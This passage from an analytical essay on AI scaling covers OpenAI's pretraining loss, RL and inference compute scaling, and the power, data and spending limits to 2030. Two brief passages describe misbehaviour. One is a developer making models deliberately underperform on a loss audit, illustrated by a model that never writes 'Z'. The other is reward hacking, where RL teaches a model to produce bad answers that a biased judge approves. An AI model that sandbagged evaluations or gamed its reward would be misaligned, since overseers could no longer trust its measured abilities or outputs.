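That is right about 2026 but too generous about the years before it. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Pretraining began improving again with GPT-5.3. The loss then fell a long way by GPT-6.2, and it is lower still for an unreleased model.

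People who said in 2024 that pretraining had stalled were therefore describing something real, at least at OpenAI. But a stall in loss counts against a scaling law only if compute was growing, and OpenAI had released a model with less pretraining compute than its predecessor. Mowshowitz treats GPT-4.5 as the exception to the flat stretch and puts its loss close to that of the later GPT-5.5. If he is right, GPT-4.5 predicted text better than the models released around it, even though many people took it as proof that pretraining had stalled. They were disappointed by how little they got from that improvement.

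### Could the shape be an artefact?

According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible.

OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a piece of code is 100 tokens under the old tokenizer and that a model's loss on it is 0.91 nats per token, or 91 nats in total. If the new tokenizer makes longer tokens and needs only 90 of them, a model that predicts the code equally well has a higher loss per token, 91/90 or about 1.01 nats. A change like this could hide real progress during the flat stretch after GPT-4 if OpenAI didn't correct for it. It can't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

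Suleyman suggests reporting bits per byte instead, which avoids the problem. In the example both models score 91 / (300 × 0.693), or about 0.44 bits per byte, because the length of the text in bytes doesn't depend on how each model splits it into tokens.

The test set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges, so it may be unrepresentative of code in general. But every model is tested on the same snapshot. If it contains unusually easy code, all the losses will be low, which doesn't create a downward trend across models. The small sample is therefore a better reason to distrust a difference of 0.01 between two models than to distrust a fall of 0.15.

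The choice of code is a bigger worry. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built the *PALOMA* benchmark from many sources of text because they did not want to assume that loss on one kind of writing carries over to others. Lourie and colleagues found a case where the ranking of two sets of models reversed when they measured loss on code instead of web text. Raschka says some future gains may come from finding the right amount of code for the training mix. A developer who adds more code will usually get a lower loss on code, even if the model becomes no better at predicting anything else. OpenAI sells coding tools, so it had a strong reason to add more code to its training data. Pachocki says he chose the company's code because it is the measure OpenAI relies on most, and he accepts that the choice of test set is a weakness.

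A lower loss doesn't guarantee more correct predictions, either. Suppose one model always gives the right token a probability of 51%. It ranks the right token first every time, and its loss is 0.67. Another gives the right token 90% in nine cases out of ten and 10% in the other, so it is wrong a tenth of the time, but its loss is 0.33. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves a more general version of this. When a new model is more confident, it has a lower loss only if its accuracy has risen enough to match. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports the same caution from Google DeepMind researchers. This problem matters less for OpenAI's series, because the models with lower loss also did better at mathematics and cybersecurity.

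Even so, Mowshowitz asks how much of that link is causal. Over the same years OpenAI was improving its post-training, its tools and its reasoning methods, and any two things that improve over time will be correlated. The mathematics results are the best evidence that the base model mattered, since they came when OpenAI switched to a base model with a lower loss. But Pachocki doesn't say whether anything else changed at the same time.

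Future loss figures may be harder to interpret than these. A developer subject to the limits on loss that Pachocki proposes would have a reason to make its models look worse. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes an extreme example, a capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z, and −ln 0 is infinite, so its loss is infinite. An auditor would notice that trick, but there are subtler ones, and a company could also have legitimate reasons to switch to a training objective other than predicting the next token. These concerns don't apply to the figures OpenAI has already published, which Larsen and colleagues accept as showing remarkable acceleration over the past year or so.

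### How much of the fall came from scale?

OpenAI plotted loss against time rather than compute, so even a smooth, steep decline doesn't test a scaling law. Such a test would require the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis, which Raschka says he would love to see.

Under Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05, scale alone could lower the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 with (0.91/0.76)^20, or about 37, times the compute. That is a plausible increase between GPT-4 and a model from 2026. The estimate is shaky, though, because the exponent comes from web text and from a formula that lets the loss approach zero.

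The significance of the fall in loss on OpenAI's code from 0.91 to 0.76 depends on the irreducible loss, or floor, and Pachocki says nobody knows where that is. If it were 0.3, the fall would have removed about a quarter of the reducible loss; if it were 0.6, nearly half. Pachocki expects loss to fall more slowly near the floor, but each small gain to bring a larger increase in intelligence. He may be right, but this makes his measure hard to test. If the curve flattens, he can say the models are close to the floor, and a sceptic can say that pretraining has stopped working.

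Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Three years of that growth is a factor of 1,000, which with the same exponent would lower a loss of 0.91 to about 0.64. But OpenAI took more than three years to reach 0.76. The floor for code may be high, or OpenAI may have used much of the added compute for other things, as the account of the chip shortage suggests. The published losses fit both explanations.

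OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-running research and investments in compute, without saying how much each contributed. Automation played a smaller part, although AI systems contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. Pachocki thinks AI systems could produce many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as they did in mathematics. He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect because pretraining research depends more on experiments.

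If Microsoft's claim is accurate, it would be direct evidence that scale isn't the only thing that matters, because two base models would have similar losses on the same code even though one needed four times the compute of the other. Under the 0.05 exponent, four times the compute lowers the loss by about 7%, enough to go from 0.819 to 0.76. The difference between two companies' recipes would then matter as much as the difference between MAI-2 Base and the model that began resolving open problems.

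### Better data or better models

Since the laboratories don't publish their recipes, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, used public ones to try to separate the progress due to model recipes from the progress due to training text. To represent each year from 2019 to 2025, they took an openly published model recipe and a public collection of training text. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and differ in network design, optimiser and training settings. The text collections run from OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which is far larger and much more carefully filtered. They trained models with different combinations of recipe and text at several compute budgets, up to 10^19 FLOP.

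The study couldn't compare the models by loss, because the training text was one of the things it varied. Instead it used the average score on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, and repeated runs with different random starting points to reduce noise.

At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12.0, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two improvements hardly interacted. Adding a data effect to a model effect accounted for 88% of the variation in scores, so a developer can use the better text without the newer design and still get most of the text's benefit.

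Multiplied together, the two factors come to about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year. Other estimates of efficiency are nowhere near each other:

| Estimate | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 2020 assumption (compute needed halves every two to three years) | 1.3 to 1.4 times | 4 to 8 times |
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.9 times | 44 times |
| Genewein and colleagues | 3 times | 729 times |

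The size of the experiment probably explains part of the difference. Its compute budget of 10^19 FLOP is about a 60,000th of what DeepMind used to train Chinchilla. Under the 20-tokens-per-parameter rule, that is enough to train a model with roughly 290 million parameters on 6 billion tokens of text. Patel and Han argue that research on models has been valuable mainly for making large runs possible. As networks and clusters grow, training becomes unstable, memory runs out, and steps that were fast become too slow. An innovation that fixes these problems shows almost no benefit in a small run without them. Their experiment should therefore understate what better models have contributed at the frontier.

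It may overstate the value of careful filtering for the same reason. A small model has little capacity, so each poor document takes up room that a good one could have used, while a large model can absorb a lot of mediocre text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer has to train on it dozens of times. Patel and Han cite evidence that this works worse than training on a larger collection of lower average quality. Developers at the frontier already train on up to 100 times more tokens than the Chinchilla rule suggests, so they run short of filtered text sooner.

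Their experiment is also weak evidence about the effect of data quantity. A run that uses 6 billion tokens doesn't exhaust even the 9 billion in OpenWebText, so most of the twelvefold gain presumably comes from better text rather than more of it. Reaching the 1.4 trillion tokens used to train Chinchilla would have required repeating OpenWebText more than 150 times, so at that scale a large part of the improvement comes from having more text.

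The choice of tests may also favour data. Researchers built some of the newer collections using filters trained to select text that raises models' performance. If they measured performance on tests like the ten that Patel and Han used, part of the gain could come from text that suits those tests.

The result also makes scaling harder to separate from research. Collecting more text is usually considered scaling and filtering it better is considered research, though both count as "data". If Patel and Han's result held for frontier models, much of the improvement that appears to come from scaling would come from better filtering. Filtering a fixed collection of text can only help so much. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, which is training text generated by models. They see no particular reason to think it fails, but if it does, they expect the main source of progress in pretraining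 to stall.

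## What do reinforcement learning and longer reasoning add?

OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so most of the company's progress in those years must have come from somewhere else. The main candidates are two newer uses of compute: reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, and extra compute at inference. Developers can use inference compute for a longer chain of reasoning, several attempts at the same question, or more steps by an agent (a model that uses tools such as a web browser).

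### The training loop

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, use a version of the loop that works like this:

1. The model writes 16 solutions to each of 48 mathematics problems, with up to about 12,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer.
2. A program checks the answers and gives each solution a reward of 1 or 0.
3. For each solution, the algorithm subtracts the average reward of all 16 solutions to the same problem. The result is the solution's advantage.
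4. The algorithm adjusts the parameters so that tokens in solutions with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens in the others less likely.
5. The updated model attempts a new batch.

If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right solution has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The loop therefore needs a base model that sometimes succeeds. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average has only about a 15% chance of solving it at least once in a group of 16.

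Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested this requirement on a toy task with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit. Applied in turn to 12345, they give 23451 and then 53451. Qu trained three small models until they could do each operation almost perfectly on its own, then used reinforcement learning to teach them sequences that mixed the two. Before reinforcement learning, none of the models solved any of 150 test problems in 64 attempts each. Two of them learned nothing from it. The third reached a success rate of 48%, probably because it had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once, according to the training logs. Qu also gave one of the failing models 100 worked examples of mixed sequences before reinforcement learning. The examples raised its success rate to 6%, and reinforcement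 learning then raised it to 45%. In this task, reinforcement learning helped only the models that could already solve an occasional mixed sequence.

### A curve with a ceiling

A success rate can't pass 100%, so it can't follow a power law for ever. Khatri and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the success rate after an amount C of reinforcement-learning compute, and R₀ is the rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the success rate approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

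Suppose, with invented numbers, that R₀ is 30%, A is 60%, B is 1 and C_mid is 2,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics chip working for an hour). After 2,000 GPU-hours the success rate is 45%. Ten times as much compute raises it to 57%, and another tenfold increase raises it to just under 60%. The formula doesn't explain why the ceiling is below 100%, but one likely reason is that the model can't learn from problems it never solves.

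The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. In the largest run, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. That is a good result, but the forecast extended only to twice the compute used to fit the curve, while Chinchilla tested a forecast at nearly 200 times the largest fixed compute budget used to make it. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems.

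The ceiling depends on the combination of model, data and method. In one comparison, computing the last layer at higher precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing longer reasoning also raised it, and a larger model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter one using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Some methods that looked better with little compute had lower ceilings. A developer who reaches a ceiling may therefore be able to raise it, though the curve can't show by how much.

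It's also hard to tell in advance whether performance will level off. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both a sigmoid and a straight line (against the logarithm of compute) to two training runs. Both fitted almost perfectly. When they extended the runs to nearly twice the compute, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off, as the sigmoid had predicted.

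Better pretraining makes reinforcement learning more productive. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, using chess so that they could vary both stages. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Models with a lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and models pretrained on more games improved faster. The best share of the total budget to spend on reinforcement learning grew with the budget, rising from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. The results on pretraining loss and amount of data also held for a language model with 1 billion parameters trained on mathematical text. The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 should therefore have made its reinforcement learning more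 productive too.

### What a gain costs

When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it published two graphs of the model's accuracy on AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition. Accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of reinforcement-learning compute in one graph and of inference compute in the other. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), noticed that the reinforcement-learning line was about half as steep. Using 100 times as much inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Ord concludes that going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take about 10,000 times the compute. A later graph for o3 shows a rise from 26% to 88% over a similar range. Extending the reinforcement-learning lines gives about 4,300 times for o1 and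 7,400 times for o3, so Ord's figure is rounded up, though real curves flatten towards the ends, which would increase the compute needed.

Ord then estimates the compute needed for a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 100 times as much pretraining compute. Earlier research suggests that the same gain takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference does, so the same gain would take a million times as much reinforcement learning compute.

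The early gains still added little to total training compute because companies started with so little reinforcement learning. When reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9%. Once it uses as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. In October 2025, Ord thought the leading companies were close to that point and that future gains would have to come mostly from inference compute, which a company pays for every time someone uses the model.

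Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer reasoning useful. It disputes the 10,000 figure because OpenAI's graphs have few points and no numbers on the compute axis, and because methods have probably improved since. Khatri and colleagues' recipe had more than twice the slope of an older one, though at much smaller scales. Doubling the slope halves the number of factors of ten needed for the same gain, so 10,000 becomes 100 and a million becomes 1,000. Ord is right that returns diminish, but nobody outside the companies knows how fast.

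Epoch AI also points out that the inference needed to reach a given level of performance gets cheaper over time. In April 2025 one OpenAI model needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December a newer one needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of performance falls very roughly five to ten times a year, but warns that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of the smaller models behind some of this decline. A company that wants the best available performance still has to pay the high initial price, before these reductions.

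### Many attempts at one problem

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to try again. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 40% in 10 attempts, 92% in 50 and 99.4% in 100. Repeated attempts can help much less when 5% is the average over a whole test. For example, a model that solves half of the problems 10% of the time and never solves the other half also averages 5%, but with 100 attempts at each problem it will solve only about half of the test.

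The formula counts a success if any attempt is right, but the user still has to find the right one. A programmer can do this by running tests. Without such a check, the user might take the most common answer, which can be wrong. If a model gives the right answer 5% of the time and one particular wrong answer 20% of the time, more attempts make the most common answer more likely to be wrong.

In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of search, coding, reasoning and tool-use tasks in which agents have to choose from one large pool of tools. Allowing four attempts instead of one increased the share of tasks solved at least once by about half. But the models often failed to pick out the successful attempt, and some got worse at choosing as the number of attempts grew. GPT-5 was generally worse at judging the models' attempts than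 the models themselves were.

### When agents keep working

The same team also had agents make longer attempts. They set a budget for the text that builds up as an agent works, including tool results. If an agent tried to finish early, they told it to continue. Accuracy usually rose at first, then levelled off or fell. In some cases it fell from the start.

Li and colleagues define this scaling plateau as the highest budget that still brings a reliable gain over the budget just below it. They compare results on the same tasks at both budgets and count the average gain as reliable if it exceeds a margin for chance. For Qwen3-235B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, search accuracy rose reliably as the budget grew from 64,000 to 112,000 tokens. The step to 128,000 brought no reliable gain, so the plateau was 112,000.

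Finding no reliable gain doesn't rule out a small one, because a calculation based on 189 tasks with one run each could easily miss it. However, the team also saw agents fail tasks at large budgets that they had solved at smaller ones. The team suggests that the growing history interferes with earlier correct reasoning, though some of the failures were probably due to chance, because every run started afresh. Having an agent summarise its progress, or giving it feedback from GPT-5, could raise scores but didn't remove the plateau.

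The study tested models from 2025 and made them continue even when they would otherwise have stopped. It also left out newer methods that compress an agent's history. The plateau is therefore good evidence that extra steps can be wasted, but it doesn't establish a general limit on how long an agent can work usefully.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

If reinforcement learning only makes a model better at finding answers it could already produce, pretraining sets the limit on what it can achieve. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for this view. It compares models before and after reinforcement learning by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them in mathematics,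 programming and visual reasoning when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen.

| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt, problem 1 | 10% | 90% |
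| Success per attempt, problem 2 | 2% | 0.01% |
| Average with one attempt | 6% | 45% |
| Average with 200 attempts | 99% | 51% |

Training has made the model much more useful to someone who asks once, but the model has almost lost the ability to solve the second problem.

Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning to check whether it had reached the right answers by luck over hundreds of attempts. Of the 25 hardest questions it solved on a school mathematics test, 24 had at least one sound solution. Guessing is also very unlikely to produce a program that passes all its tests. Yue and colleagues also found that training a model on a stronger model's solutions did widen the range of problems it could solve, so their measure can detect new abilities.

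Some experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can also add new skills. Qu describes one by Yuan and colleagues, who taught a model two functions separately and then used reinforcement learning to teach it to combine them. The skill carried over to new settings. The model in Qu's own study that went from no observed successes to 48% is a similar case. In chess, Shen and colleagues found that on easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened good moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes promoted a correct move that had started with a probability below 5%, but it also reinforced wrong moves.

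Cheng and colleagues found that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the task. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, one model solved fewer problems from the 2024 AIME than before when given 1,024 attempts at each. On a task called BoxNet, which the base model rarely solved, the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. On a set of 240 questions, the trained model used fewer strategies per question than the base model, but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the base model's 16 attempts. This is weak evidence that the training produced new strategies, because a strategy that the base model uses 2% of the time has a 72% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts. Their mathematical analysis shows that changing how often a model uses its existing strategies is enough to raise or lower the share of problems it can solve in many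 attempts.

Qu argues that the question has no answer until someone specifies what the base model can already do. This seems right, and it removes much of the disagreement. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so in the strictest sense reinforcement learning can only change probabilities. But if a proof takes 100 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it will complete the proof about once in 10^30 attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate for each step to 99%, the model will complete the proof 37% of the time. In practice that is a new ability, even though the model could already do each step some of the time.

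In OpenAI's post, Pachocki describes reinforcement learning as one way to "elicit the latent capabilities" of a pretrained model. He says that GPT-4 could already reason productively step by step, and that this led the company to develop reasoning models. The proof shows how far elicitation could go. Yue and colleagues found that it doesn't happen automatically, at least in the open models they tested, and they suggest more training and better exploration as possible remedies.

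### Tasks without an answer key

Much human work has no answer that a program can check, but training on mathematics might still help a model do it if the model learns general habits of reasoning. Cheng and colleagues tested this by training two models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but did not help on every other task. Forecasts of further progress were also less accurate outside mathematics. A high score on checkable problems is therefore a poor guide to how well a model does other tasks.

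The alternative is to use a judge, which can be a person or another model. Patel's believer expects models to recognise better work than they can produce, but the agents that Li and colleagues tested often couldn't recognise their own successes. Even a fairly good judge can approve more bad answers than good ones when good answers are rare. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are good, and a judge approves 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Of every 1,000 answers, the judge approves 9 good ones and 99 bad ones, so about 8% of the approved answers are good.

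If the judge's mistakes were random, reinforcement learning could average them out, because a good answer would still be nine times as likely to win approval. But judges tend to repeat the same mistakes, and may, for example, favour confident or long answers. The algorithm strengthens whatever earns the reward, so the model could learn to write bad answers that the judge likes, and more compute would make it better at this.

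## Can compute, data and money keep growing?

Pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning all need more compute for each further gain, and pretraining also needs more text. Whether developers can keep getting more compute and text depends on power stations, chip factories and lenders as well as research.

### The largest run possible by 2030

Training compute has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). For the largest language models, Epoch AI estimates a factor of about 5 a year since 2020, with a range of 4 to 6. The largest training run it knows of is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

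In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be possible by the end of the decade. That is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and 400 times that used for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. If training compute grew fivefold each year from Grok 4's level, it would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP in early 2029.

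The table gives the limits in that analysis. An H100 equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip at the time.

| Limit | What one developer could use by 2030 | Largest run this allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
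| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Not a matter of supply | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Latency limits how fast a model can be trained. Each training step has to pass through all the network's layers and back, which takes a minimum time however many chips there are. Developers can process more text in each step, but beyond a certain amount this improves the model very little, so they have to run more steps one after another.

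Epoch AI expected power to run short first. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 H100s, which needed about 27 MW including cooling and other equipment. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected chips to become 4 times as efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last 3 times as long. The power needed would therefore rise about 200 times (5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3)), to about 6 GW, or about six times what a large aluminium smelter uses.

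Epoch AI estimated that American data centres would have about 90 GW of capacity by 2030, and that other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW. If the best-supplied company got a third of that remainder and put 80% of its share into one training run, the run would have about 8 GW, which is just enough.

That estimate now looks cautious. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI had 1.9 GW of power at the end of 2025, three times as much as a year earlier, and that its internal forecast for 2027 is in the low double digits of gigawatts. If the forecast is right, OpenAI will have at least a third as much power in 2027 as Epoch AI expected for all American AI in 2030. However, it will need much of that power to serve users and run experiments.

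### What the building sites show

According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is growth of about 3.3 times a year, well short of fivefold. Developers can make up the difference by linking sites, training for longer or using lower-precision arithmetic, but they don't want to train a model for several years, and precision has a lower limit.

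According to Epoch AI's table of sites, Colossus 2, built by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, reaches 1.1 million H100 equivalents in July 2026, and Meta's Hyperion is due to have 3.7 million at the start of 2028. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. If Hyperion ran at 40% of its theoretical speed for 100 days, it could complete a training run of about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP. Using 8-bit arithmetic and training for 300 days would raise that to 7.7 × 10^28. Epoch AI's figure for 2030, about 2 × 10^29, is 2.6 times larger still, an increase that takes less than a year at the recent rate of growth. The 2030 estimate is therefore feasible on current plans, though this calculation assumes that one model uses a whole site for most of a year.

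Larger sites also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that xAI finished the first Colossus in 122 days, but that clusters of that size usually take one to two years and the largest data centres often take longer. It forecast Hyperion for late 2029 or 2030. The table of sites gives a newer date, about two years earlier. If Meta keeps to that plan, construction has been less of an obstacle than it seemed.

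Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* again finds that growth can continue to the end of the decade. It names a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible causes of a slowdown. These depend mostly on what people choose to do, so they can't be predicted by analyzing physical supply.

### The stock of human text

In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people (range: 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion). The estimate excludes low-quality text and allows for training on the rest more than once. They expected developers to be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

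The Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives a similar date. At that ratio, 300 trillion tokens are enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters, which takes 6 × (15 × 10^12) × (300 × 10^12) = 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. That is 54 times Grok 4's compute, which fivefold annual growth would reach in about two and a half years, around the start of 2028. At the same ratio, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 820 trillion tokens. Developers who use more tokens per parameter will run out of data sooner.

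Epoch AI's range for data in the table of limits is higher because it also counts images, video and audio, which might triple the supply. The top of the range is 50 times the bottom, which reflects great uncertainty about the value of this material. A model may learn much less about reasoning from a million tokens of video than from a million tokens of textbooks.

Developers can also use the same text again. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured the value of doing so in 2023 by training about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. They fitted this formula:

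D_eff = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and D_eff is the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful. The fitted constant R* is about 15.4. Four passes are worth 3.7 times as much as one, so almost nothing is lost by repeating the text. Sixteen passes are worth only 10.6 times as much as one, and 40 passes about 15.2 times. More passes can never raise this above 16.4 times, presumably because the model has by then learned nearly everything it can from the text.

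A shortage of text might matter less than is often reported. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, limited data adds only about 0.01 nats per token to the loss of a model trained on 300 trillion tokens. But that estimate extrapolates to 600 times as much text as the largest run used to fit the formula. And if Gwern is right that the last hundredths of a bit of loss depend on reasoning, they are the part developers most want to remove.

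### Training on text written by models

A language model can write as much new text as a developer will pay for, but careless training on this synthetic data makes models worse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this problem, called model collapse, in a 2024 paper. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement training set, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Later models lost the rarer features of the original text and eventually wrote nonsense.

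Sampling alone can cause this. Suppose a word makes up one in 1,000 words of human text. A model that has learned this frequency perfectly still has a 37% chance of leaving the word out of a 1,000-word sample (0.999^1000). If it does, the next model trained on that sample can't learn the word, and neither can any model after it. Real training sets are far larger, but they also contain much rarer facts.

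Collapse was much milder when Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original data in each generation. Also in 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that in a simple statistical model, the error grows with every generation if synthetic data replaces the earlier data. If researchers instead add synthetic data to all the earlier data, the error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times its starting value. They found the same contrast in experiments with language models. Developers have no reason to throw away their human text, so runaway collapse is unlikely to limit them.

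Even when synthetic data does no harm, it may not replace the missing text. A model's output contains no facts about the world beyond those in its training data and prompts. It can still be useful if something outside the model adds information, such as a program that rejects wrong answers. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry learned from about 100 million computer-generated examples, whose proofs a logic program had derived, and solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems in 2024. Synthetic data is therefore promising in mathematics and programming. It is less promising in medicine or history, where models can usefully reorganise what people have written but can't check it against the world.

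### A growing share of a slower total

The leading laboratories have increased their compute partly by taking a larger share of the world's supply. In Epoch AI's analysis of who uses AI compute, Josh You estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock tripled that year. He put OpenAI and Anthropic together at 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started from 20% and their compute quadrupled each year while the world's tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow hardly any faster than the world's.

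The world's supply of AI computing capacity is also growing more slowly than it was. Epoch AI estimates that the total has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. It separately estimates that the capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of only about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 in 2023. The total can't keep growing faster than the additions to it, so unless growth in the additions speeds up, growth in the total will fall towards a factor of 2.5 a year.

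Speeding them up would take a great deal of money. You expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. You starts from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 and calculates that, to keep up fourfold growth from there, spending would have to more than double every year, even as chips improve. He thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

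Even so, plans for 2027 are large. Google DeepMind's Goodnight site is due to have 2 million H100 equivalents in October 2027, and a site in Cedar Rapids is due to have 3.5 million in November. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, and its compute spending is growing fourfold a year.

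### How many years a budget buys

Cheaper chips make a budget last longer. Epoch AI calculates that the performance a dollar buys has risen about 49% a year since 2023, with a margin of 36% to 66%. If compute grows fivefold a year, spending then has to grow 5 / 1.49, or about 3.4 times. The number of years before spending reaches a limit is:

years = ln(limit / starting cost) / ln(5 / 1.49)

The data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 700,000 H100 equivalents in March 2026 and cost about $35 billion.

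| Most that anyone will spend on one system | Years of fivefold growth, constant prices | Years of fivefold growth, cheaper chips |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| $1 trillion | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| $10 trillion | 3.5 | 4.7 |

The $200 billion limit comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which projects that the leading system in 2030 will cost that much, contain two million chips and need 9 GW of power. A trillion dollars is about what the whole world will spend on AI infrastructure in 2026, and it would support fivefold growth only until about the end of 2028. Raising any limit tenfold adds another 1.9 years. The last column is a little optimistic, because buildings and power connections don't get cheaper as fast as chips do.

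Slower growth can continue for much longer on the same money. If compute grows 2.5 times a year, it can keep growing for six and a half years before spending reaches a limit of $1 trillion.

### Who lends the money

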